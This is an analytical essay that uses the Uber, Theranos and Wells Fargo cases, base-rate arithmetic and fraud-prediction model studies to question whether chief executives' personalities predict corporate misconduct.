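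A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, *Current Month (March 2025)*, 2025). He lost his appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and Uber avoided charges through a settlement in 2022. A study that looked only at chief executives would miss Sullivan's conviction, just as it would miss finance chiefs' involvement in false accounts.

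Kalanick lost his job over other matters. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber, and the company hired the former US attorney general Eric Holder to investigate its culture. Holder's firm recommended giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other people, appointing an independent chair and strengthening the board's oversight. The board adopted all the recommendations in June. Kalanick resigned about a week later, after five large investors demanded it, but kept his seat on the board until the end of 2019.

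In July 2022, the Guardian and its partners published the Uber Files, based on a leak of about 124,000 internal documents. The documents describe a "kill switch" that cut off access to company data when officials raided Uber's offices. Kalanick's spokesperson denied that he had authorised anything that would obstruct justice. The documents cover only 2013 to 2017, and no similar archive has leaked from Khosrowshahi's years, so they make the contrast between the two chief executives look sharper than the evidence allows.

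### What stopped and what continued

| Practice | What happened to it | Likely influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launching without permission | Became rarer | Most American states had legalised ride-hailing by mid-2017 |
| Using Greyball against officials | Uber announced a ban in March 2017 | Press exposure, while Kalanick was still in charge |
| Hiding the 2016 breach | Khosrowshahi disclosed it in November 2017 | A new leader with no part in the cover-up |
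| Uninsured drivers in London | Courts convicted Uber in 2014 and again in 2019 | Weak checks on drivers' documents |
| Treating drivers as contractors | Continued in the United States | Employing them would cost much more |

The disclosure of the breach is the best evidence that the change of leader mattered. Soon after Khosrowshahi arrived, Sullivan told him about the hack, but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing and did not say how much Uber had paid. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, dismissed Sullivan and told the public. The FTC then withdrew from a settlement it had agreed with Uber and prepared a tougher one.

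Even so, almost any chief executive hired from outside might have made the same decision. A new chief executive can blame an old scandal on his predecessor, but he shares the responsibility if he keeps it secret. The decision may therefore reflect Khosrowshahi's position as much as his character.

Uber's treatment of drivers changed less. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a campaign that persuaded Californians to exempt them from a law that would have made many drivers employees. The campaign was lawful, but changing the law was still part of Uber's business plan under the new chief executive.

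Regulators have also continued to act against Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. The FTC (2025) sued over Uber's subscription service, Uber One, alleging that the company charged people without consent and made it hard to cancel. Cancelling could take as many as 23 screens, according to the complaint (FOX 11, *FTC Uber lawsuit*). By the end of 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia had joined the case.

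Uber denies the claims, and no court has decided whether they are true. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Unable to Toss All of FTC’s Subscription Cancellation Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge dismissed part of the case but let other deception claims proceed. If the FTC is right, Uber still breaks rules, but different ones from before, and many large consumer companies face complaints of the same kind.

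### London's two refusals

London provides the best comparison of the two periods because the same regulator applied the same test in both. Transport for London (TfL) must decide whether a minicab operator is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. Uber had held a licence since May 2012, so the dispute there, unlike the one in Portland, was about how it behaved as a licensed company.

TfL refused to renew Uber's London licence on 22 September 2017. Khosrowshahi had taken over only weeks earlier, so the decision was in effect a judgement on Uber's conduct under Kalanick. *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), published by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of TfL's barristers, lists the main grounds. Uber had given TfL and the High Court misleading information about how it took bookings, and its sister companies had used Greyball abroad. Uber had failed to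 report complaints of crimes by drivers and had encouraged drivers to use an obviously flawed online medical service.

Uber first accused Transport for London (TfL) of giving in to special interests. By the appeal hearing in June 2018, the company accepted that TfL had been justified in refusing it a licence, and based its appeal on the changes it had made since. The magistrate criticised Uber's past "gung-ho" attitude, according to HuffPost UK's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*, but granted a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years.

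English courts had already considered how much a change of management should count. The *Skeleton Argument of Transport for London*, a filing for the 2018 appeal, cites a case in which three London casinos lost their licences for breaking gaming law. New owners then bought the companies and replaced all the managers. The court held that the earlier misconduct was still relevant, but so was evidence that the new managers could and would run the casinos differently.

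In November 2019 TfL refused Uber a licence again. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) credits the company with improving its culture and leadership and dealing openly with the regulator. But a flaw in Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers. The appeal judgment, Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), counts 24 such drivers and 14,788 trips. They used the accounts between August 2018 and January 2019, about a year into Khosrowshahi's tenure and while Uber was on its probationary licence.

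Uber had been slow to understand the problem and had given Transport for London the impression that it was solved when it wasn't. London's taxi drivers' association called this a cover-up. The judge disagreed, finding "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead", and granted Uber an 18-month licence.

The difference between the two refusals gives some support to the idea that leadership mattered. Both involved poor information and risks to passengers, but the first also concerned software built to deceive officials, while the second mostly concerned weak systems. A new chief executive can stop a deliberate practice with an order, but checking the documents of 45,000 drivers takes more than an order, because it needs staff and working software.

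The court also heard that Uber's regulatory breaches in London fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. Some of the fall must be due to the pandemic, since Uber's worldwide ride bookings were about three-quarters lower in that second quarter than a year earlier. But if trips in London fell by as much and breaches depended only on the number of trips, breaches would have fallen to about 14 rather than four, so Uber's controls had probably improved.

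Khosrowshahi was in charge at the start and end of this period, so a change of chief executive cannot explain the improvement. Regulatory pressure is a better explanation. In February 2019 Uber started a programme to eliminate breaches, and the second refusal led it to make further changes to its software testing. The judge also called the interventions of Uber London's board "critical" to his decision. The Mayor of London (2018) had already credited the first refusal with forcing Uber to overhaul its operations. The Mayor had an interest in saying so, but Uber's own witness conceded in 2020 that some changes were reactions to TfL. TfL has since granted Uber two licences of two and a half years each, and TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024) reports the latest.

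### Lyft under different leaders

Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had a similar business and similar incentives. One of its founders, Logan Green, ran it until 2023. If Kalanick was the reason Uber defied taxi law, Lyft should have followed it noticeably more closely.

Lyft began offering rides from drivers without commercial licences in 2012, before Uber did. That November, California's regulator fined Lyft, Uber and a third company, Sidecar, $20,000 each. In April 2013 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, complained in a policy paper that Uber had held back while its rivals went ahead, and announced that it would now do the same wherever regulators tolerated it. When Lyft tried to launch in New York in 2014, state officials went to court to stop it, and Lyft agreed to use city-licensed drivers, as Uber already did there.

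Uber and Lyft also behaved alike in Austin, Texas. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* cites a local newspaper column that called their conduct "corporate civil disobedience". Both left the city in 2016 after voters kept a fingerprint-check requirement for drivers, and returned a year later when the state overruled the city.

Uber and Lyft also faced similar claims in later years. Uber paid $20 million to settle FTC claims that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn, and in 2024 Lyft paid $2.1 million to settle similar claims. In 2023 both companies settled with New York's attorney general over money wrongly deducted from drivers' pay, Uber for $290 million and Lyft for $38 million. Uber is much larger, so the difference in amounts is weak evidence of which company behaved worse.

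Uber and Lyft differ most clearly in deception. Nobody has reported a tool like Greyball at Lyft, or a comparable cover-up of a data breach. This could reflect Lyft's leaders, but Lyft also operated only in the United States until late 2017, so it had fewer hostile governments to avoid, and it attracted less attention from reporters and leakers. Even at Uber, which journalists watched closely, Greyball stayed secret for about three years.

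Founders ran both Uber and Lyft, so founder status cannot explain the difference either. Lyft's fights over taxi licences also faded as states changed their laws, even though it kept the same chief executive, so Uber's would probably have faded too if Kalanick had stayed.

### What one succession cannot separate

The business model seems to account for most of the open defiance of taxi law, because Lyft did the same under different leaders and both companies largely stopped once the law suited them. It also accounts for the continuing disputes over drivers' status. Leadership is a more plausible cause of the secrecy, because a ride-hailing company did not need to hide a breach from the FTC, and Uber became more candid with regulators after 2017.

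But much else changed at about the same time. Holder's recommendations had strengthened the board's oversight before Khosrowshahi arrived. In early 2018 the Japanese company SoftBank made a large investment, which brought new directors and ended the extra votes attached to some early shareholders' shares. Uber was also preparing for its May 2019 stock market listing, which would have required more careful disclosure under any chief executive. Reporters and prosecutors were watching the company more closely too. One change of leader at one company is not enough evidence to work out how much credit belongs to Khosrowshahi and how much to these other changes.

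The timing of Kalanick's departure makes the comparison even less reliable. Unlike a chief executive who dies or falls ill, he left at the height of a scandal, when investors wanted a different kind of company and chose his successor to provide it. Companies in that position tend to improve partly because another year as bad is unlikely. Someone who predicted in September 2017 that Uber would hide less under its new chief executive would probably have been right, but could easily have failed to foresee the insurance convictions and the second refusal in London.

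## Theranos: a founder who deceived investors

Elizabeth Holmes, founder and chief executive of the Californian blood-testing start-up Theranos, raised hundreds of millions of dollars with false claims about the company's technology and business. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. People cite this case, too, as proof that a founder's character can lead to fraud. There is little doubt that she was personally responsible, but it is much less clear that anyone could have predicted the fraud from her personality, because people mostly drew that connection after it was exposed.

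### What the device could do

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it until 2018. She told investors that its analyser could perform a full range of laboratory tests on a small blood sample from a finger prick, according to the Justice Department's *Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty Of Investor Fraud*. She also said the analyser was faster and more accurate than conventional machines, most of which need a larger sample from a vein.

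According to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), a Ninth Circuit ruling, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only 12 ran on the Edison, the one device of its own that it used for patients. It ran other tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. The Edison often failed quality control, in which staff test a sample whose correct result they know. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, put the failure rate at about one in four.

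The Wall Street Journal began reporting on these problems in October 2015. Around the same time, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos's laboratory without notice. It reported in January 2016 that failings there put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos then reviewed its data and voided every result the Edison had produced. In July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and ban Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

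In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Theranos, Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of raising more than $700 million through fraud (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. She gave up majority voting control of Theranos, paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company (Quartz, *SEC accuses Theranos and CEO Holmes of massive fraud*).

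### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors brought criminal charges in June 2018. The jury reached its verdict on 3 January 2022:

| Counts | Charge | Verdict on Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty |
| 3–5 | Fraud against three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | No unanimous verdict |
| 6–8 | Fraud against three investors in the 2014 share offering | Guilty |
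| 9 | Fraud against a patient | Dismissed during the trial |
| 10–12 | Fraud against patients | Not guilty |

One patient testified that Theranos had wrongly told her she was HIV-positive. But the patient counts concerned money, and prosecutors had to show that fraudulent advertising had induced people to buy tests, as the Idaho State Bar's *Elizabeth Holmes Theranos Founder CEO and Convicted Felon* (2022) explains. The acquittals therefore do not mean that patients got reliable results. A separate jury later convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those about patients.

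The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison (11¼ years) and Balwani to 155 months, and ordered them to jointly repay $452 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in February 2025, and refused to rehear Holmes's case that May (Local News Matters, *Court unanimously denies Theranos CEO's request for rehearing on fraud conviction*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal in October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

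In March 2026 the trial judge cut Holmes's sentence to 10¼ years. He relied on a new guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year*, 2026). Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 (Lindsay, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*, 2026). She still maintains that Theranos was a failure but "not fraud" (Dark Daily, *Holmes says life in prison is 'Hell'*).

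### Which statements were lies

The jurors' verdicts did not list the statements they thought fraudulent, but some jurors explained their reasoning afterwards. According to San Jose Inside's *What It Was Like on Elizabeth Holmes Jury for 18 Weeks*, juror Susanna Stefanek said they quickly agreed on the four guilty counts because Holmes had given investors inaccurate financial projections and altered reports. The reports appeared to show that drug companies had endorsed the technology, but Holmes admitted adding the companies' logos herself.

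Some of what Theranos told investors could have come from excessive hope, but other statements concerned facts that Holmes was in a position to know:

| What investors heard | What was true | Could optimism explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The device could run a full range of tests accurately | It ran 12 tests and often failed quality control | As a hope for later versions, but not as a description of the Edison |
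| Revenue would reach about $1 billion in 2015 | In 2015 Theranos reported total income of $1.9 million to the tax authorities | Partly, but she knew how little the company was earning |
| Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, would soon offer the tests in many more stores | Walgreens was reducing the number of planned stores | Only until she knew about the cuts |
| Drug companies had validated the technology | They had not | No |
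| The military was using the device on the battlefield | It never did | No |
| Theranos ran all its tests on its own machines | It ran many on other manufacturers' machines | No |

The trial judge made a similar distinction when he refused to release Holmes during her appeal. In the *Order Denying Motion for Release Pending Appeal* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he noted that several of her statements, such as the claim that Pfizer had endorsed the technology, were false whether or not the technology worked.

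Holmes's responsibility for the projections is less clear than her responsibility for the logos. Balwani told the Securities and Exchange Commission that he built the financial model, that he didn't think anyone else had modified it, and that Holmes may not have known most of its assumptions. The judge kept these statements from the jury as hearsay. But Holmes regularly received information about the company's finances, so she had good reason to doubt a $1 billion forecast, whoever prepared it.

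### How far optimism explains the fraud

Schrand and Zechman describe how an executive can start with a hopeful overstatement and then need larger ones to hide the gap between claims and results. Theranos fits this account in some ways.

In 2008 and 2009 Theranos began working with drug companies that were to study its technology. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos gave evasive answers to technical questions and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. According to prosecutors, Theranos was "underwater" by 2009 (Courthouse News). In 2010 it formed a partnership with Walgreens. In emails to Walgreens, Holmes described the reports with the added logos as independent validation by the drug companies.

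Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. It began testing patients in Walgreens stores in the autumn of 2013. That November, Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week. The following month, Holmes told investors on a recorded call that Theranos had been doing "a lot of work for special operations command". The company raised much more money in 2014, using projections of rapid growth.

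The pressure for cash and the growing promises both fit a gradual move from optimism to deceit. If the Edison had started working well in 2014, some of the claims would have become true, and perhaps few people would have asked about the earlier ones. Opening in pharmacies also suggests that Holmes had some faith in the technology, since every wrong result given to a patient could have exposed the problem. Even in 2016, when a new laboratory director told her the Edison had apparently never worked properly, she blamed the laboratory's procedures. She may have believed that, or she may have been making an excuse.

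But the altered reports are hard to explain as honest mistakes that grew, because putting another company's logo on a report is deliberate from the start, even if the first benefit was small. The staged demonstrations were also deliberate. Theranos took blood from important visitors and led them to believe that a device in the room was testing it. The device was running a "null protocol" that did not test the blood, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines.

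Holmes probably believed the technology would eventually work but deliberately lied about how far it had got. Her optimism may explain why she kept going for so long.

### Why the deception lasted

Theranos was a private company, so it didn't have to publish the accounts and risk disclosures required of listed companies. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so short sellers had no easy way to profit from exposing it. Investors depended heavily on what Holmes and Balwani chose to show them.

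The board was poorly equipped to notice a technical problem. Its members included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and General James Mattis, none of whom had run a medical laboratory. Even a more expert board would have had trouble removing Holmes, because she controlled most of the votes.

Some investors also skipped checks that would have revealed the truth. Anyone who asked Pfizer about the report with its logo could have learned that Pfizer had not approved it. Investors in the 2013 and 2014 rounds had signed statements that they could bear losing their entire investment, so they may have felt less need to investigate. However, an investor who asked for a demonstration might have been shown a staged one. Theranos's business partners had better information. Pfizer had scientists who could recognise an evasive answer, and Walgreens could see how often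 staff in its stores drew blood from a vein instead of a finger.

Balwani's role also complicates any explanation based on Holmes alone. He joined Theranos in 2009, oversaw the patient laboratory and dealt with Walgreens. Cheung testified that she left after he questioned her qualifications and told her to process samples without question, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. He and Holmes were in a relationship for most of this period, and the court tried them separately because she said he had abused her. Like Uber's security chief, Balwani would not appear in a study of chief executives, even though he was convicted on more counts than she was. His involvement doesn't remove Holmes's responsibility, since she added the logos herself and testified that "ultimately all roads" led to her.

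These conditions help explain why the fraud lasted, but not why it began. Many private start-ups have a powerful founder and trusting investors, and there is no reason to think most of them forge endorsements.

### Character judged in hindsight

Explanations based on Holmes's personality have the same weakness. The Idaho State Bar's talk from April 2022, three months after the verdict, has a section called "What made Holmes Different?" that lists her childhood aspirations and her sway over investors. AP's *Former Theranos CEO Holmes guilty of fraud and conspiracy* (2022) instead presents the case as exposing a "culture of hubris and hype" in Silicon Valley.

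Someone who already knows about a fraud will look for signs of it. Before 2015, an admirer could have described Holmes's ambition as vision and her secrecy as a way to protect valuable inventions. After the fraud became public, the same traits looked like warnings, though her behaviour may not have changed. We therefore can't tell from a description written after the verdict whether a careful observer would have been suspicious in 2013.

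These accounts also leave out founders who behaved in much the same way and committed no fraud. Suppose 300 of 1,000 founders are secretive, persuasive and certain of success, and ten of those 300 commit fraud while none of the other 700 do. Of the 300 who fit the description, 290, or about 97 percent, would commit no fraud. Someone who studied only the ten fraudsters could still easily conclude that these traits cause fraud, because all ten would have them.

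A fairer test would use interviews Holmes gave before anyone suspected Theranos, and interviews from the same years with founders of similar start-ups. Raters who didn't know what happened to each company would score the interviews, and researchers would then check whether the scores predicted fraud. This would be hard to do with Holmes because so many people would recognise her words, and one founder would be far too small a sample.

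The trial judge twice considered whether Holmes was likely to deceive people again, and both times he gave considerable weight to her circumstances. In 2023 he found that she was not a danger to the public, partly because her crimes had depended on her influence and position at Theranos. In 2026 prosecutors objected that she planned to return to healthcare technology and was advising her partner's start-up, which was developing a diagnostic device. The judge replied that her notoriety would bring close scrutiny and make a similar fraud less likely to succeed. He was applying legal tests, but his reasoning fits the view that opportunity matters as well as character.

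### Hiding the truth and defying the law

Theranos relied on deception, whereas Uber defied taxi licensing rules openly and depended on public support. Theranos could not have won its patients' support for inaccurate blood tests, and investors would probably have withdrawn if they had known the truth.

Theranos also kept regulators from seeing how poorly the Edison performed. Laboratories must pass proficiency tests, which check whether they get the right answers on standard samples. Mark Pandori, a former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines while testing patients' samples on its own. Cheung also testified that regulators received results from conventional methods, not the Edison. The closest parallels at Uber are Greyball and the hidden data breach rather than its launches without a licence.

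The difference matters when judging a company's leader by past violations. City officials could easily find out that Uber was operating without permission, but exposing Theranos took former employees, reporters and an unannounced inspection. Cheung reported her concerns to CMS after she left, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution credits the Wall Street Journal's articles and the regulator's audit with exposing the deception. An investor who compared the two companies' public records in 2014 would have found several disputes with regulators at Uber and probably nothing serious at Theranos.

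## From an average association to a forecast about one company

An investor who cannot trust a start-up's public record might turn instead to research on chief executives' traits, which reports averages across thousands of companies. Even a real link between a trait and misconduct is a poor guide to the one company she is considering, mainly because serious misconduct is rare.

### How the link with leaders varies

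Leaders' traits seem to matter most for what executives do personally. Investigators were seven times more likely to name a chief executive as a perpetrator of fraud if that executive had a legal record, but companies led by such executives were only about twice as likely to be involved in fraud. Other findings show a weaker link or none. Kutter found that chief executives generally had less effect on financial offences than on other kinds, and found no relation between their ability and financial offences. Founder-led companies had no more enforcement releases than others.

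The direction of the association can also change with the type of offence. Founder-led companies had fewer environmental violations but more workplace injuries. Companies with overconfident chief executives had worse safety records in a study of injury rates but better ones in a study of industrial accidents.

Some results depend on which measures researchers choose. In another essay in his dissertation, Kutter re-examined the link between executives' share-based pay and misreporting. Earlier studies had measured company size, pay incentives and misreporting in many ways. Swapping one common measure for another often changed the t-statistic, which researchers use to judge statistical significance, by more than the usual threshold for a significant result. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Personality is harder to measure than pay, so the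 results of trait studies probably depend at least as much on the choice of measure.

### What doubled odds mean for one company

Suppose 2 percent of ordinary companies commit a fraud in a given year, and a trait in the chief executive doubles the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

ordinary odds = 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204

odds with the trait = 2 × 0.0204 = 0.0408

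chance with the trait = 0.0408 / 1.0408 = 3.9 percent

So an investor who avoided every company whose leader has the trait, expecting each to commit fraud that year, would be wrong about 96 of every 100.

She would also miss most of the fraud. If 200 of 1,000 chief executives have the trait, their companies will commit about eight frauds in a year, and the other 800 companies will commit 16.

The trait matters more over a long tenure. If each year were independent, the chance of at least one fraud in ten years would be 33 percent with the trait and 18 percent without it. The real figures would be lower, because frauds often last several years and years with fraud tend to cluster at the same companies. Even at 33 percent, two-thirds of leaders with the trait would go ten years without a fraud.

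### Choosing between two candidates

A board choosing a chief executive may care less about the absolute risk than about which of two candidates is safer. Suppose a trait and later misconduct have a correlation of 0.2, about as strong as the link Kutter found between the same chief executives' records on safety and on other non-financial offences. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen leaders has the worse record is

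1/2 + arcsin(0.2) / π = 0.5 + 0.201 / 3.142 = 56 percent

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. The score is more useful when the candidates differ greatly. If one candidate scores two standard deviations above the average and the other scores two below, the score would be right about 72 percent of the time, but a board will rarely have to choose between candidates that far apart.

These figures assume the board can measure the trait perfectly. If its measure correlates with the trait at only 0.5, the correlation with misconduct falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the higher scorer has the worse record 53 percent of the time. For the usual narcissism index, which correlated with an established questionnaire at only 0.26 among the public, the figure would be just under 52 percent.

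Measurement error weakens the fraud forecast too. Suppose the measure labels 200 of the 1,000 chief executives as having the trait, but is right about only half of them. The labelled group contains 100 people with the trait and 100 without, so its fraud rate is 3.0 percent. The unlabelled group includes the 100 people the measure missed, and its rate is 2.2 percent. The error reduces the gap between the two groups' fraud rates from 1.9 percentage points to 0.7.

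Most published associations already reflect this kind of error because researchers found them using imperfect measures, so shrinking those results again would count the error twice. The calculation matters when someone applies a psychological theory about the trait itself to an executive they know only from interviews and press coverage.

### How much fraud goes undetected

The true rate of fraud is higher than the recorded rate. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the gap using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for hidden problems. Journalists and short sellers also examined these companies closely.

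The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the scandal and came to light afterwards. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. The detection rate in normal times is then

share of other companies with an exposed fraud / share of Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

If frauds came to light at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of former Andersen clients, for example, investigators would normally find one fraud in three. The actual best estimate was close to that, at 33 percent, with a margin of error from 24 to 45 percent. The estimate varied with the measure used, from 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52 percent for enforcement releases.

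The first assumption has decent support. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal. The second is too strong because some frauds surely went undetected even under this scrutiny, so the true detection rate is probably lower. Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, mostly inferred from lawsuits that companies settled, and the data come from the years around the dot-com boom, when fraud was unusually common.

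If the rates of 2 and 3.9 percent in the earlier example counted only recorded frauds, and investigators found one in three frauds in both groups, the true rates would be about 6 and 12 percent. The trait would then be a more serious warning, but about 88 of every 100 companies whose chief executive had it would still be free of fraud. Undetected fraud also makes forecasts hard to score, because some apparent false alarms will be companies that committed fraud and weren't caught.

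### Forecasting fraud from the accounts

Accounting researchers have tried for decades to predict fraud from companies' published figures. They usually judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fraudulent year higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss.

In *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), the accounting researcher Yang Bao and colleagues reported an AUC of 72.5 percent for a machine-learning model and 67.2 percent for an older statistical one. They trained their model on earlier years, tested it on 2003 to 2008, and used it to flag the 1 percent of companies with the highest scores each year.

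Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, re-ran the model and found that some long-running frauds appeared both in the years used to build it and in the years used to test it. The model could therefore score well by picking out companies that were in the data used to build it. The published version correctly identified 16 fraudulent years, or 4.5 percent of the years it flagged. With the problem removed, it identified nine, or 2.5 percent, slightly below the older model's 2.63 percent.

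Bao, Ke and colleagues disputed the criticism in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* but later published a correction. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) gives the corrected counts as ten frauds for the new model and eight for the old one. The AUC hardly changed, so the new model was still better at ranking companies overall, but it had lost most of its advantage among the highest scores, which matter most to an investigator who can examine only a few companies.

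A success rate of 2.5 percent is better than chance, since enforcement releases covered only 0.7 percent of the company-years in the data. But it means about 39 false alarms for every correct warning. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2022) compared seven models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they identified. They judged all seven too expensive for auditors to use.

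Some of those false alarms may be frauds that the regulator never pursued. Gow points out that no enforcement release seems to have targeted Enron itself, although its chief executive and chief financial officer both went to prison. If enforcement releases cover about half of comparable frauds, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, and the other half look similar in the accounts, the number of correct warnings might double, but most warnings would still be wrong.

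### Whether facts about executives improve the forecast

Schneider and Brühl (2023), in *Disentangling the black box around CEO and financial information-based accounting fraud detection*, tested whether facts about the chief executive make fraud-detection models more accurate. They added six facts, none of which measures personality: age, gender, time in the job, whether the executive had an MBA, whether the executive also chaired the board, and the size of the executive's professional network.

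Schneider and Brühl tested the models on 9,054 company-years, of which 59 were fraudulent. The table compares logistic regression, the traditional statistical method, with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The counts are calculated from their reported accuracy rates.

| Model | AUC | Fraudulent years found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, accounts only | 68.8% | 27 | about 1,060 |
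| Logistic regression, with facts about the chief executive | 75.9% | 39 | about 2,090 |
| Random forest, accounts only | 91.3% | 53 | about 1,505 |
| Random forest, with facts about the chief executive | 92.9% | 51 | about 1,131 |

In the better model, the extra facts removed about 370 false alarms but caused the model to miss two more fraudulent years. Having fewer false alarms would help a regulator, but about 96 percent of the company-years the model flagged still had no recorded fraud.

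The real gain may be smaller. Schneider and Brühl split the company-years at random, so different years of the same fraud could appear in both the training and test data. Walker found the same problem in the earlier model. Facts about the chief executive could make this worse. Few people share the same age, time in the job and exact network size, so a flexible model may learn to recognise individuals who have already committed fraud. Network size and age were the two most useful of the six facts. Schneider and Brühl warn that their results may be too optimistic.

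The patterns are also hard to turn into advice. On average, chief executives in fraudulent years were about three years younger than the rest and more likely to chair the board. But when the model combined several facts, it associated fraud with older chief executives who did not chair the board.

Tests on company performance are larger but no more encouraging. In *Revisiting the CEO effect through a machine learning lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing who the chief executive is improves a forecast that already uses information about the company. They used 20 years of data on 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives, and found no substantial improvement in close to 100 versions of the model. This fits the suspicion that estimates of the CEO effect are large partly because the models are fitted to the same years they are supposed to explain.

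*Contextualized CEO Effect* reaches a different conclusion by using written material, including executives' biographies. Adding this text raised the share of variation in performance that the model could predict by 3.54 percentage points. But the text also described each company's circumstances, so the chief executive may account for only part of the gain. Neither study examined misconduct, and no one has tested whether a personality score would improve a good fraud model.

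### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The false-accounts scandal at Wells Fargo is a useful contrast to Uber and Theranos because no founder was in charge. John Stumpf, the chief executive when it broke in 2016, was a career banker. The misconduct began before he took over from Richard Kovacevich in 2007.

According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, Wells Fargo began to put more emphasis on sales volume in 1998. Between 2002 and 2016, employees forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' consent and moved customers' money into those accounts to make them look active. Senior managers in the Community Bank, the retail division, knew about such practices by 2002. In 2004, an internal investigator called the practices a "growing plague".

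Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, attributes the sales misconduct to targets that became increasingly hard to meet. Some managers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their staff several times a day to check on sales. Employees who took part blamed this pressure most often, ahead of the bonuses. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations, and its leaders kept blaming bad employees for the problem.

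The share of new accounts that customers put more than a trivial sum into roughly indicates how many they wanted. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose above 95 percent by 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from 2007, peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell. Stumpf was chief executive for nearly all of this rise and fall, so his character cannot explain the change of direction. The bank had begun to moderate its targets in 2013 and was also giving misconduct more attention, especially after a newspaper exposed it in Los Angeles.

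Leadership still mattered at Wells Fargo. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, resisted scrutiny, and her division kept the board from learning how many employees it had dismissed. Stumpf championed the sales strategy and was slow to question it or replace her. Wells Fargo's directors describe him as an optimist who refused to believe that the sales model was seriously flawed, though they wrote this after the scandal and had some interest in blaming executives who had already left. They also found that the bank's decentralised structure gave the Community Bank too much freedom. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee likewise describe a bank divided into separate businesses, whose heads were told to "run it like you own it".

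A study that scored Stumpf's personality would have missed Wells Fargo's sales targets, its structure and what happened in the years before he took over. The $3 billion settlement came in 2020, more than three years after he left, so a study that relied on penalty dates would attribute it to a successor.

### Why famous failures mislead

Books and articles about corporate misconduct usually start with a scandal and work back to the person in charge. This makes personality look more important than it is, partly because some scandals make better stories than others.

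Suppose 20 percent of chief executives are flamboyant, and they are no more likely than others to preside over a scandal. Of 100 scandals, 20 will then involve a flamboyant chief executive. If journalists make half of those famous, but only one in ten of the other 80, the public will hear about ten scandals with flamboyant chief executives and eight with other chief executives. More than half of the famous scandals will involve a flamboyant chief executive, even though flamboyance is unrelated to misconduct in this example.

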